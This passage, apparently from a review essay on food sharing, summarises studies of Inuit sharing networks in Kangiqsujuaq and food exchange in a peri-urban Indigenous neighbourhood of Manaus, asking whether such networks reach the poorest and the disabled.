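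Enforcement can sustain almost any rule, including a cruel one. Simmons described relatives who wanted to stop abandoning the old in societies where the old themselves insisted on the custom. Pressure on a man to feed his blind uncle helps the uncle only if the neighbours already think that blind uncles should eat. Allen-Arave and colleagues suggest that Ache help for the needy, which others may enforce, could have spread because groups with such customs did better than groups without them. A group that feeds all its needy members probably keeps more of its temporarily sick alive, which is an advantage. Feeding those who will never recover uses more food without adding to this advantage, so competition between groups favours feeding everyone in need only if the two kinds of help are hard to separate in practice.

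### Who receives food in Kangiqsujuaq and Manaus

If any of these forces were strong enough to direct food to whoever lacked it, the poorest households should have the most people giving to them. Ready (2018) examined this in *Sharing-based social capital associated with harvest production and wealth*, a study of Kangiqsujuaq, a village of about 750 people, nearly all Inuit, in Arctic Quebec. People there buy much of their food, but also hunt caribou, seal, beluga whales and geese, and share the catch. In 2013 and 2014, about two in five residents had trouble getting enough to eat.

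Ready asked 110 of the 145 Inuit households whom they shared local food with most often, and left one unusual household out of the analysis. She compared two possibilities. If sharing makes up for poverty, households with small catches or little wealth should receive from more households than others do. If it works as insurance, productive hunters should mostly exchange with each other.

Poor households did not receive food from more givers than rich ones. Households that gave to many others received from many, entirely because pairs of households gave to each other. Having food to give takes equipment, money and skill, so most two-way sharing connected productive and fairly wealthy hunters, and poor households that caught little had few ways to join in.

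There were two exceptions. Households with old people received food from more households, although they did not give to more, and so did those headed by single women, though more modestly. Single women were poorer and caught less, but households with old people owned slightly more vehicles than others and caught no less. Villagers seem to have helped certain categories of people they thought deserving, and these categories matched actual hunger only roughly. They left out poor young men, whom people expected to hunt for themselves.

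Part of the reason is that people don't always know who needs food. A resident recalled that a girl had been starving without the neighbours knowing, and said, "I wonder who needs food but I don't know who." Everyone can see who has eaten in a camp of thirty people, but not in a village of 750. A general rule of helping the old and single mothers saves villagers from having to ask, but it misses people in need who are neither. Scarcity also discouraged sharing. After a quota limited the beluga catch, hunters in Akulivik, a village on the Hudson Bay coast, hid their meat to avoid sharing it, and some in Kangiqsujuaq did the same.

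Ready counted relationships rather than kilograms of food, so a poor household with one generous brother may have eaten better than it appears. She also did not measure disability. The treatment of the old suggests that a visibly disabled person might count as deserving, but the treatment of poor young men suggests that someone with a less visible disability might not.

Wright, Piperata and colleagues (2026), in *Food sharing networks in a multi-ethnic, predominantly indigenous peri-urban community*, found a similar link between giving and receiving in Parque das Tribos, a neighbourhood on the edge of Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, where Indigenous migrants of 34 peoples live alongside others. In 2022 the team asked members of 106 households whom they exchanged food and other help with, and separately whether they had gone short of food in the past month. More than three quarters of the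 households were moderately or severely short of food.

Households with larger and better-connected networks felt more secure about food. Nearly half of the relationships went both ways, and people who gave to more partners generally received from more. One participant described giving chicken eggs to other Indigenous people and getting fish, bananas and manioc flour from them. Severe food shortage was more common in households where someone had a formal job (41%) than in the others (31%), perhaps because the pandemic had interrupted wages and food prices had risen.

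The networks may not have caused the food security, since a family with enough to eat has more to give away and can keep more partners. The interviews took place only once, and Wright and colleagues warn against inferring cause from them. They found participants through community leaders' lists and meetings at the community centre, which probably missed the most isolated households and would have had trouble reaching anyone who couldn't leave the house.

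Even so, poverty did not exclude every household. One family of four, three of them children, had no wage earner and lived on a government allowance, yet it had an unusually large network and was only mildly short of food. In both places, households probably kept partners mainly through what they had to offer. A disabled adult there would have depended a good deal on whether someone else at home could send out eggs, fish or a share of a seal.
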